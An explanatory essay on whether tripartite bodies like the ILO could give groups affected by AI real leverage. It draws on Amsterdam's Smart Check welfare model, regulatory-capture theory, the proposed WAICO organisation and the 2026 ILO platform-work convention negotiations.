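# Tripartite structures and the leverage of affected groups over AI deployment

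## What is a tripartite structure, and what would count as leverage?

A tripartite structure is a body in which government and two organised groups from outside government hold formal seats. The best-known example is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency where employers and workers have voted alongside states on international labour standards since 1919. Its record bears on whether people affected by AI systems could gain a real say over how governments and companies use those systems.

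### A welfare model in Amsterdam

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Its developers trained it on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. During an investigation, officials can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payment may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from one of the city's policy advisers. The city hoped that the model would flag fewer people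 while catching more real errors.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the use of the model. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of the people the model would score, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the project used a great deal of personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications. The developers removed age from the model and cut the number of variables. But the council could only advise, and the city went ahead with a trial on live applications in the spring of 2023.

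Elected councillors had little more say at that point. They learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the journalists that the city council was "being informed" and had no vote on the system.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city reported fewer false alarms than under the old method and an inconclusive bias test. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than before, did no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that, in addition to the interviews, city officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back the aggregate results. Both accounts agree that the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, so Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of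 the city's executive) in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council endorsed his decision the following April, when the Participation Council no longer existed.

### How workers got seats at the ILO

Workers at the ILO obtained much more than Amsterdam's claimants did, at a time when governments were frightened. La Hovary (2015), in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois*, a legal study of the organisation, recalls that by 1919 strikes had spread across Europe, even to Switzerland and the Netherlands, which the war had not devastated, and that the Bolshevik Revolution was holding out in Russia. She quotes an earlier historian of the ILO, who considered "merely a consultative and preparatory role" for labour out of the question in those conditions. An organisation meant to offer workers an alternative to revolution had to include them. According to 1914-1918-online's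 *International Labour Organization* (2020), the commission that drafted its constitution at the Paris Peace Conference worked fast, partly because revolutionaries in Hungary and Bavaria were trying to set up soviet republics.

Fear was only part of the reason. David Morse, who later led the ILO, stressed what workers were owed. Morse's *Before Versailles* describes wartime workers' conferences demanding guarantees in the peace terms in return for workers' service in the factories and on the battlefield. The historian Tosstorff, in *The International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization*, goes further and calls the union federations the real driving force. He also shows that they came to demand much more than they got. At Leeds in 1916, unions from the Allied countries still left the final decisions to governments. By February 1919, at Berne, a wider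 union conference wanted half the votes in a new labour parliament whose decisions would bind states. The unions got one delegate in four from each country, and treaties that national legislatures could still reject.

The one delegate did have an independent vote, which was new. The drafting commission explained in its report, preserved in the U.S. State Department's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (1919), that industry would not have confidence in the new conference unless employers and workers could express their views "with complete frankness and freedom", so each delegate had to be able to speak and vote independently of the government that sent him. The commission argued over how many votes governments should have relative to employers and workers, and settled by a narrow majority on two for each government.

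The ILO had 187 member states in May 2026, when the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, described its structure in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). It has three main organs. The highest is the International Labour Conference, which meets every year. Each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. Together they adopt non-binding recommendations and conventions, which are treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. The Governing Body is the executive, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, and it sets the Conference's agenda. The International Labour Office is the secretariat. It is not tripartite, and its civil servants may not take instructions from any government or outside body.

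How the employer and worker groups choose their representatives matters as much as how many seats they hold. The ILO constitution (consolidated text, 2015) requires a government to choose its employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, if such organisations exist. The Conference can refuse a delegate by a two-thirds vote if it finds that a government has broken this rule. Employer delegates elect the employer members of the Governing Body, and worker delegates elect the worker members. A group that chooses its own representatives in this way is a constituency.

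### Councils, panels and forums

People use "tripartite" loosely for almost any committee with a mixed membership, and this blurs differences that matter here.

An advisory council such as Amsterdam's may contain the right people, but the authority that consults it makes the decision and may also abolish the council. Members of an expert panel, by contrast, are chosen for their knowledge. The ILO has such a panel, the Committee of Experts, whose 20 members review how states apply conventions. The International Court of Justice notes that they sit in their individual capacity. Unlike worker delegates, who are expected to represent the unions, these experts are not supposed to take orders from them.

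Open multi-stakeholder forums are harder to define because they vary so much. *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, by Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, describes how the ILO has joined many such partnerships over recent decades, alongside other international bodies, companies and civil society. It contrasts these looser arrangements with the ILO's formal core, where a fixed set of actors deals with one another under fixed rules. A looser forum can admit groups that nobody considered when the ILO was founded in 1919, but participants without a defined seat also lack a defined share in the decision. The paper adds that the groups inside the ILO's core have every incentive to keep things as they are, which is a drawback to consider before copying the design.

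### Leverage, and five powers that might produce it

Affected groups are people whose work, income, liberty, health or treatment an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. In Amsterdam they included the welfare applicants, who never used Smart Check, and the caseworkers, because the city intended the model to eventually replace the person who made the first selection. A body modeled on the ILO would have had an obvious seat for the caseworkers' union but not for the applicants.

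Deployment means using a system on real people or tasks, as distinct from building it. Smart Check was in development for more than three years before its deployment began with the first live applications in 2023.

Leverage is the ability to make a decision turn out differently than it otherwise would have. By this demanding test, the Participation Council had leverage over the removal of age from the model, which both accounts credit to it, but none over the decision to run the pilot. Whether it had leverage over the end of the project is less clear. The council had warned of discrimination, and the pilot then gave grounds for the warning. Groot Wassink, the alderman, said he could not have justified continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have attacked him for it. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also urged the city to stop that same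 month. The council's objections may have made the political danger easier to see, but nobody has shown that the alderman would have decided otherwise without them.

A group can also have leverage without the change it brings about being good. When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to using caseworkers alone, and the city's own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals.

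Five formal rights can give a group leverage, and bodies differ in which of them they grant:

- Information is the right to know that a system exists and how it works. The Dutch government's algorithm register, for example, carried a public entry on Smart Check which disclosed that the model used 15 data points and that an employee would check its result.
- Voice is the right to put a view to the people deciding, as the Participation Council did in its letter of March 2022.
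- A vote is a share in the decision itself, such as a worker delegate casts at the ILO's Conference.
- Standing is the right to start a complaint or a court case that must be answered. Dutch civil rights activists used it against SyRI, a national system that combined government databases to look for possible welfare fraud, as Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, recounts.
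- Stop power is the right to suspend a deployment, directly or through a court, until a condition is met. Groot Wassink could halt Smart Check on his own authority; the activists needed a court to halt SyRI.

A seat guarantees very little of this. Seats on the Participation Council came with information and voice. The ILO's constitution provides for several kinds of participant who may attend but not vote. Delegates may bring advisers, who speak only if their delegate asks and the Conference president gives special permission. The Conference may add technical experts to its committees "without power to vote", and representatives of other international organisations may take part on the same terms. Even a full delegate can lose the vote. If a government nominates a worker delegate but no employer delegate, or the reverse, the one it nominates may sit and speak but not vote. This removes any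 advantage a government might gain by sending only the side it prefers.

A vote also does not give a delegate standing or stop power. A worker delegate can help pass a convention on dangerous machinery and still have no right, as a delegate, to switch off a machine. The founders intended something close to this. George Barnes, the British delegate who presented the scheme in 1919, admitted to the peace conference that he had once had more faith in penalties, but said the new organisation would rely mainly on publicity and goodwill. If a national legislature rejects a convention, the state's only remaining duty under today's constitution is to report from time to time on its law and practice. Unions and employers' associations can file a formal complaint against a government that fails to apply a convention it has ratified. This is a kind of standing, though weaker than access to a court,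 and it is held by organisations and used against states.

Affected groups can also have leverage without a seat. The activists who brought down SyRI did so through a court, without needing a seat on any body that ran the system. The number of seats a group holds is therefore a poor measure of its leverage unless we also know which rights come with those seats and which rights the group has without them.

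### Rules, approvals and responses to harm

"A say over AI" could refer to three different decisions. One is about general rules, such as whether a city may score benefit applicants for risk and, if so, on which characteristics. Dutch opinion is split on this. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit auditor, would allow such profiling under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender, while Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions. IJmker complained that Amsterdam had followed many protocols for Smart Check without deciding, as a matter of policy, what sort of profiling it considered justified.

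Another decision is whether to approve a particular deployment, here the 2023 pilot. That decision depends on details that a general rule cannot anticipate. For instance, when the city's analysts first tested the model in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The analysts reweighted the training data until the rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were even, but a different bias then appeared in live use. A group that wants to influence an approval needs to see test results like these before the launch date.

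Another stage is the response to harm once a system is running. Amsterdam's pilot was small, and the city stopped it within the year. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents in its childcare benefits system, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. At this stage affected people hold the best evidence, because the harm has happened to them, and standing is more useful to them than a vote on the next set of rules.

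Seats for affected groups may therefore produce leverage over some decisions but not others. The ILO's experience covers these decisions unevenly. Its Conference writes general rules, and its supervisory bodies deal with governments that have broken the rules they accepted. But the ILO doesn't approve individual factories, machines or pieces of software, so its history offers only an analogy for the middle decision, the one Amsterdam's claimants lost.

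## Why might a third party with its own rights improve regulation?

In *Tripartism* (1991), later a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite offer a theory about decisions the ILO never makes, such as whether a particular firm may run a particular machine. They take the rules as settled and ask who should be present when a regulator applies them. They want a public interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, to join the regulator and the firm as a full third player. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

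Ayres and Braithwaite call this tripartism, but the rights differ from those of a worker delegate at the ILO. The union safety representative described in *Responsive Regulation* has no vote, but she goes round the workplace with the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector wrongly declines to shut down a machine, the representative can pursue the shutdown herself, with the same legal standing as the inspector. Of the five powers, she has information, voice and standing, and her standing gives her a route to stop power. When the book was written, most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

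### The game between regulator and firm

The argument for a third player starts from a game with two, which Ayres and Braithwaite took from the political scientist John Scholz. A firm has to reduce its sulphur pollution. It can look for the most effective way of doing so, or do as little as it can get away with. The regulator can overlook technical violations by a firm that is making a real effort, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. Scholz put figures on the four outcomes, in tons of sulphur removed each year and in the firm's annual costs:

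| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gets an extra 25 tons removed by being strict, whatever the firm does. For example, the regulator might insist on a smokestack scrubber even after the firm has found a better method. If both follow these incentives, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate) but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

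The regulator and the firm can escape this dilemma if they expect to keep meeting. The regulator can play tit for tat, staying flexible until the firm cheats and then being strict until it cooperates again. Whether this works depends on δ, the value a player places on the next round relative to the present one. It is lower for a player who is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff when both defect (the punishment), and S the payoff from cooperating when the other side defects (the sucker's payoff). Cooperation is stable if δ exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal one half for each player, so the next round must be worth more than half as much as the present one.

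The conditions that sustain cooperation also favor corruption. An inspector who visits the same firm every year can build trust with its managers, but can also take regular bribes from them. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. A third of the agencies had not started a single prosecution in three years. These findings fit equally well with healthy cooperation and with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and narrow their discretion, but these also destroy the relationships on which cooperation depends.

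### Why some capture is desirable

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. A captured regulator gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its original goals. At α = 0 the regulator is independent, and at α = 1 it cares only about the firm's payoff.

Invented figures can illustrate what happens in between. Suppose the regulator and the firm each get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 while the other gets 0. Facing a cooperative firm, the regulator gets 8 from flexibility and 10 × (1 − α) from strictness, so it stops harassing the firm once α passes 0.2. Facing a firm that cheats, it gets 4 from punishing and 10 × α from looking away, so it keeps punishing until α reaches 0.4. A regulator with α between these two values is therefore flexible with cooperative firms but still punishes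 cheats. A firm that expects this does best to cooperate, even if the two will never meet again.

Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. It benefits society because the independent regulator in their model counts the harm from pollution but ignores the costs of regulation to the firm, whose owners and workers are also part of society. They distinguish it from two harmful kinds of capture. In inefficient capture, the regulator and the firm start out cooperating, but the firm begins to evade the rules and the regulator stops punishing it. In zero-sum capture, they start out hostile to each other and end up with the same unpunished evasion, so the firm gains at the expense of the public and its honest competitors.

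Efficient capture is not always possible. If mutual defection in the invented example were worth 1 to each side instead of 4, the regulator would begin to tolerate cheating at α = 0.1, before it stopped being too strict with honest firms. Any firm with enough influence to get fair treatment could then also get away with cheating, and would prefer to. Outsiders also cannot observe α. Ayres and Braithwaite are agnostic about whether the cooperation they see in practice comes from efficient capture or from repeated dealings. They hope that a professional culture can separate fair treatment from tolerance of cheating by making it shameful for regulators both to pester firms that cooperate and to let cheats go.

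### The price of silence

The third player is meant to make the harmful kinds of capture too expensive. Suppose, in another invented example, that evading a rule saves a firm 10 and that keeping the regulator quiet, through lobbying, friendship or bribes, costs it 4. The firm gains 6 by capturing the regulator. Now suppose a public interest group can read the regulator's files and take the firm to court. If keeping the group quiet costs another 7, the firm would have to spend 11 to save 10, so it complies. If it costs only 3, the firm spends 7 and still gains 3.

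A firm has to bargain for the group's silence only because the group can harm it. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, so the city had no need to bargain for its agreement. This is why the right to sue matters so much in the theory. The US False Claims Act, for example, lets private citizens sue firms that defraud the government. After Congress strengthened the Act, they brought many cases, mostly against defence contractors.

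A group that sells out for 3 is a serious weakness in the scheme, and Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is competition for the role. If the firm in the example had to silence two such groups, it would spend 10 and break even, and with three it would make a loss. The rivals need not be active yet. Members who discover that their leaders have taken the firm's money can vote them out, or leave and found a new group, which the firm would also have to pay. Some activists will not sell at any price, and then the firm has wasted whatever it spent on the others. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

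Even the possibility that a group will turn up can be useful. One of the authors worked in the early 1980s at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 product standards committees at a time. It turned down some invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it might still join.

Although Ayres and Braithwaite favor rivalry, the simplest version of their scheme seats only one group at a time, which the state or a federation of groups would select. They expect this to cause the least delay and to spare everyone "a babble of many conflicting voices", but it excludes other groups. When the US Environmental Protection Agency brought interest groups into negotiations over new standards, critics complained of a closed shop, although the talks were generally well received as an improvement on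 litigation. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that one group is too few for writing rules, as opposed to enforcing them.

The group can be self-interested. Car rental companies, for instance, might be well placed to enforce rules on the quality of cars. But any group needs money and expertise. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism will fail if the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they want the state to pay for technical consultants as well as grant rights. Benefit claimants who received a city's bias tests, for example, could do little with them if they had nobody to interpret them.

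### When the third player is a zealot

A group that refuses every bribe may also reject any deal, even a sensible one. In the pollution game, it might sue to have the scrubber installed after the firm had already removed the sulphur by a better method, and the firm would then not use the better method next time. Any single group with standing can do this, so each additional group makes capture harder but cooperation more fragile. The model does not establish which effect is larger in general.

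Ayres and Braithwaite call zealotry their major concern. They note that union leaders can sometimes win more votes through a glorious defeat than through a quiet settlement, and that an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. They also report a finding that seems to count against tripartism. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. However, Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may itself provoke complaints. Tripartism would also provide a seat and information, which is far more than a right to complain.

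Their main reply is that exclusion produces zealots. A group that expects to be shut out of the next negotiation has reason to demand all it can in this one. A group without information cannot reward honest firms because it cannot tell which firms are honest. The reply is plausible, but information alone would not be enough. In any single round of the game, a group does better by being strict, even when it knows the firm is cooperating. The restraint has to come from a secure role in future rounds, which gives the group something to lose.

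The evidence for this is thin. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the powerful union federations of Australia and Sweden, which rarely gave up practical gains for symbolic victories. For Australia, they rely on what one of them saw in four years of meetings between unions, business and government. They also expect judges to restrain zealots, who would have to win in court against the evidence of both the regulator and the firm. The abstract of *Tripartism* describes the case as "purely theoretical" and calls for people to try the idea in practice.

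*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups. In the game, a firm buys influence from one player at a time, so each new player raises its costs. But if a firm can change what everybody believes, including the public interest groups, adding a player need not raise its costs in the same way.

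### Industry influence over AI rules

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, led from Trinity College Dublin, identifies 27 mechanisms through which AI companies try to influence regulation. It sorts them into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The list includes familiar methods such as lobbying and the revolving door between government and industry. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Less obvious methods include sponsoring academic conferences and complaining publicly that rules are unfair.

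The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They tested their categories on 25 articles drawn at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. Two team members read each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law.

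The total depends heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but in only 3% of those from Reuters. They selected the Reuters articles by searching headlines for terms such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "regulat", which favours stories about companies in conflict with governments. Before discussion, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and chose no mechanism in common in 35. The final labels therefore required considerable judgment, though they are not necessarily wrong.

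Birhane and colleagues also define capture much more broadly than Ayres and Braithwaite do. Their definition includes breaking a privacy law or exaggerating what a product can do, and a company may do either without changing any regulator's mind. They say their study cannot show whether any of this affected regulatory outcomes. The figure of 249 is best read as a count of conduct that journalists reported, and the list of mechanisms is probably more useful than the total.

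A third party could counter some of these problems more easily than others. A group with a seat and access to the regulator's files would learn about private meetings and one-sided submissions, and could contest them. If a company ignored the law and the regulator did nothing, the group could sue. It would have more trouble with the revolving door, since an official hoping for a job in industry may be lenient without leaving a trace in the files.

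A third party's rights would help least against persuasion. A successful public campaign can reach the regulator and every group at once, so adding another group makes the firm's task almost no harder. The team found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. In one of the mechanisms they describe, a government adopts the industry's way of describing an issue.

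### Proposals for an international AI body

Plans for an international AI organisation offer outside groups much less than Ayres and Braithwaite would. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang recommends adding an advisory council modelled on the ILO, in which affected communities, technology developers and member states would have an equal voice. At the ILO's Conference, each country's government has two votes and its employers and workers have one each, although Huang thinks all three have one. States would therefore hold a smaller share of this council than of the Conference. They would risk little by accepting the council, because it could only advise. Affected communities would gain a voice, and perhaps a vote on the council's advice, but the proposal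 does not give them a right to information, a way to bring a case, or any power to stop a deployment.

Huang has reasons for leaving the decisions to states. Only a treaty between governments can create binding obligations, along with inspections and procedures for settling disputes. Giving each state an equal say also offers poorer countries some protection against domination by the few that lead in AI. Campaigners can attract attention without obtaining any rules. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause on the most powerful AI systems, and no regulation followed. At WAICO's launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar case for including more states, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But equality among nations doesn't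 help people whose own government is deploying the system that harms them, as Amsterdam's welfare applicants would have found.

Another option is to rely on experts. Huang cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose safety standards almost every country follows, although a state may depart from them if it notifies the organisation. Such bodies know their subject and can often agree on technical grounds where diplomats would bargain. A general assembly of diplomats is poorly equipped to answer some of the questions AI raises, such as how to explain a model's decisions. Huang objects that expert bodies can only make recommendations, so he would place their committees inside a treaty organisation.

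Birhane and colleagues describe how AI companies fund doctoral programmes and pay academics who publish under their university affiliations, which makes it harder to find experts with no ties to the industry. Experts may also miss what matters to the people affected. Amsterdam's expert reviewers, for example, all approved Smart Check.

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Cao and Sun (2026) write in *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

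The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) describes an organisation with only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. Membership is open to all states, and the Council decides by consensus or, if it can't reach one, by a two-thirds majority. Magliveras mentions no seats for unions, companies or affected communities, but companies may contribute money if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A commentary from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, suggests that the lack of outside seats would suit China, which prefers state-centred international forums to those that also admit companies and civil society.

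The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create something like Huang's advisory council without amending the treaty. An advisory council created this way would depend on the goodwill of the states it advised.

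## How do seats and votes at the ILO become influence over a rule?

Employers and workers at the ILO depend less on governments' goodwill than such a council would, because they vote at three points in making a convention. The Governing Body chooses the subject, a committee of the International Labour Conference settles the wording, and the full Conference adopts or rejects the result. The Office writes the drafts between these votes. A worker's vote counts for more at some points than at others, which affected the bargaining over the first global treaty on platform work, adopted by the Conference in June 2026.

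### How a subject becomes a draft

Governments, international organisations and representative organisations of employers and workers may suggest subjects for a convention, and the Governing Body chooses among the suggestions. Its members first try to reach a generally acceptable agreement without voting. If they fail, they vote, with one vote per member, which gives governments half the votes and employers and workers a quarter each. Ten of the 28 government seats go automatically to states "of chief industrial importance", including the United States and China.

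If a government formally objects to a subject, the ILO constitution lets the Conference keep it on the agenda by a two-thirds vote. The same majority can add a new subject to the following year's agenda. A group can also have leverage before any vote takes place, and voting records don't show it. La Hovary quotes the ILO scholar Francis Maupain, who warns that the Office may drop a topic, or weaken a controversial conclusion, because it expects one of the groups to object.

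Once the Governing Body has chosen a subject, the Office surveys national law and sends out a questionnaire. Governments reply, and since 1987 the rules have also provided for consulting employers and workers. The Office drafts a first text from the answers. The Conference usually discusses the text in two successive years, each time in a committee with government, employer and worker members, and the Office revises it in between. The plenary then votes on the committee's final version.

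Much of the bargaining happens in private. Employers and workers each settle their position among themselves and normally present a united front. La Hovary likens the two groups to political parties because their delegates vote with their group rather than their country. Governments have no such discipline and tend to vote by region.

### What a vote is worth

The three groups have equal voting power in a committee that drafts a convention, however many members each sends, so employers and workers together hold two-thirds of the votes. In plenary they hold only half, because each government has two delegates there. Equal voting in the committee is valuable because the plenary normally adopts the committee's text unchanged. The Governing Body also had many committees with equal voting until a 2011 reform removed almost all of them. La Hovary cites Diller, who attributes the reform to governments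 that preferred to decide in plenary, where they have more votes.

A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass in plenary, and abstentions do not count as votes cast. If all 187 member states sent full delegations, there would be 748 delegates: 374 from governments, 187 from employers and 187 from workers. If everyone voted, a convention would need 499 votes.

Now suppose that every worker votes yes and every employer votes no. The workers supply 187 of the 499 votes, so 312 of the 374 government delegates, or five in six, must supply the rest. If the employers abstain instead, only 561 votes count. Two-thirds of 561 is 374, so the workers need just 187 government votes, which is half. Other combinations follow from the same sum:

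| Employers | Governments not in favour | Government votes needed, if all workers vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote no | Vote no | 312 of 374 (five in six) |
| Abstain | Vote no | 187 of 374 (half) |
| Vote no | Abstain | 187 of 374 (half) |
| Vote yes | Vote no | 125 of 374 (one third) |

Employers cannot block a convention by themselves. They have 187 votes and need 250 to prevent a two-thirds majority, so they must win another 63 from governments, about a sixth of the government votes. The same is true of workers. Governments can't adopt a convention if both groups oppose it, because even a unanimous government vote would fall 125 votes short of two-thirds.

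Because of the quorum, abstaining can be a more effective way to oppose a text than voting against it. According to the ILO's *International Labour Conference Guide* (2025), a vote is invalid if the votes for and against total less than half the number of delegates attending and entitled to vote. At full attendance the quorum is 374. If all the employers and 188 government delegates abstain, only 373 votes remain, and the text fails even if all of them are in favor. If one of the abstainers voted no instead, the text would pass, because 373 to 1 meets the quorum and is far above two-thirds.

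Actual totals are smaller because not every state takes part (165 did in 2014) and a state that falls two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote. The proportions hold as long as absences are spread evenly across the three groups.

### When employers oppose a text

Employers have won by refusing outright and by abstaining. In 1997 and 1998 the Conference discussed contract labour, meaning work done by people who depend on an employer but are not legally its employees. The employers declared their "implacable opposition" to any instrument on the subject, and the Conference abandoned it. La Hovary treats this as an important exception, because drafts that have been through so much discussion and compromise seldom fail.

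In 2005 a convention on fishing missed its quorum after the employers abstained. They said they did not want the ILO to become a "graveyard" of standards that states never ratified. The Conference adopted a fishing convention two years later, so the abstentions only delayed a treaty.

Employers have also lost. They did not support Convention No. 100, on equal pay for men and women, and they overwhelmingly rejected No. 175, on part-time work. They also cast most of the votes against No. 189, on domestic workers, and most of the abstentions, but all three conventions passed. In 2006 the Conference adopted a recommendation on the employment relationship although 94 delegates, all of them employers, voted against it. Supporters needed at least 188 votes to overcome those 94.

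The 2006 recommendation dealt with which workers the law should treat as employees, a question close to the one employers had blocked in 1998. By then employers could no longer keep the subject out of the ILO's standards, although a recommendation is not binding. Employers and workers do not always oppose each other. Employers started the ILO's discussions on bringing informal work into the formal economy, and the convention on the worst forms of child labour passed unanimously.

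### What each side wanted for platform workers

Many of the drivers, couriers and data labellers who find work through apps are in much the same position as the contract workers of 1998. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes how companies treat them as self-employed even where software sets their pay, assigns their tasks and suspends their accounts. The ILO's presentation on the negotiations, *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, dates the start of the process to a meeting of experts in October 2022. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in March 2023, and the Office sent out its questionnaire in January 2024.

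The workers wanted a binding treaty. According to *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026), a column by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, their demands included accountability for algorithmic decisions and openness about how platforms set wages, assign tasks and judge performance. They also wanted companies to cover work-related costs, and employee status to depend on the facts of the job, whatever the contract called it.

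The employers wanted the ILO to guide national law rather than write it. The World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), a statement by an employers' federation, warned that a new standard could be redundant or contradict existing national rules. Some negotiators repeatedly proposed adding the words "in accordance with national law and practice". Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025) objected that this wording would let national rules override the protections.

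The sharpest dispute was over algorithmic management. The employers argued that regulating technology was outside the ILO's mandate, would hold back innovation, and would intrude on companies' operations and intellectual property. The United States and China sided with them in June 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights*. The two sides disagreed about whether an app that assigns jobs, sets pay and closes accounts is managing workers or just arranging sales between independent parties, in which case labour law has little relevance. If the employers had won this point, the treaty could have covered sick pay and accidents but left out the software that decides who works.

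### The 2025 discussion

Early in the June 2025 session, the committee chose a binding convention with an accompanying recommendation over something weaker. CICOPA's *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making* (2025), a report by an international organisation of cooperatives, gives the count as 1,480 to 1,064. Only 450 people represented the three groups, including 90 employers and 220 workers, so the count must reflect the weighting of votes. If all of them voted, one employer's vote counted as much as those of nearly two and a half workers, because the groups had equal weight.

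The winning side had 58% of the votes, enough in a committee but not for the final adoption of a treaty. If every worker voted yes, every employer voted no and nobody abstained, about three-quarters of the government vote was on the workers' side. To adopt the treaty in plenary against united employers, they would have needed five-sixths of it. The real split may have been different, but on these assumptions the workers had to win over more governments, persuade some opponents to abstain, or reach an agreement with the employers.

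The committee held 26 sittings and finished only a small part of the text. It agreed on the definitions, the scope and one provision on automated systems. According to CICOPA, the committee left 67 paragraphs in brackets for the following year. The employers had thus failed to keep automated systems out of the text altogether, but most of the detail was still undecided.

Outside organisations could speak during the process but could not vote. CICOPA's secretary general called for a binding convention, partly so that cooperatives would not have to compete with platforms that avoided labour standards. Human Rights Watch supplied comments throughout the drafting.

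### From the Office's drafts to a private deal

In August 2025 the Office sent out a full draft for comment. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, wanted negotiators to treat the text agreed in June as settled and build on it. It argued that an overwhelming majority of governments had joined the workers in asking for progress on automated systems, data protection and the closing of accounts. Replies to the Office favoured leaving the agreed text alone, but also favoured a shorter convention, based on principles, with more room for national differences.

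The Office revised the draft accordingly in March 2026, moving some details from the convention to the recommendation, including specific bans on processing data about workers' private conversations or union membership. This must have seemed a modest concession, because everyone expected the Conference to adopt both documents in June.

When the committee met again in June 2026, employers and workers reached an agreement between themselves and brought it to the governments. In its closing statement of 11 June, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union called the procedure "unacceptable" and complained that governments had received the agreement "as a fait accompli", without a chance to discuss the whole convention meaningfully, but it still welcomed the convention.

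The voting rules help explain why governments had so little room to oppose the deal. In a committee, employers and workers together control two-thirds of the votes, so no combination of governments can outvote them. In plenary, with full attendance, they would need only a third of the government votes to pass the treaty. A government that disliked the deal could still have campaigned to defeat it, but it would have had to explain why it was blocking a treaty that both employers and unions supported.

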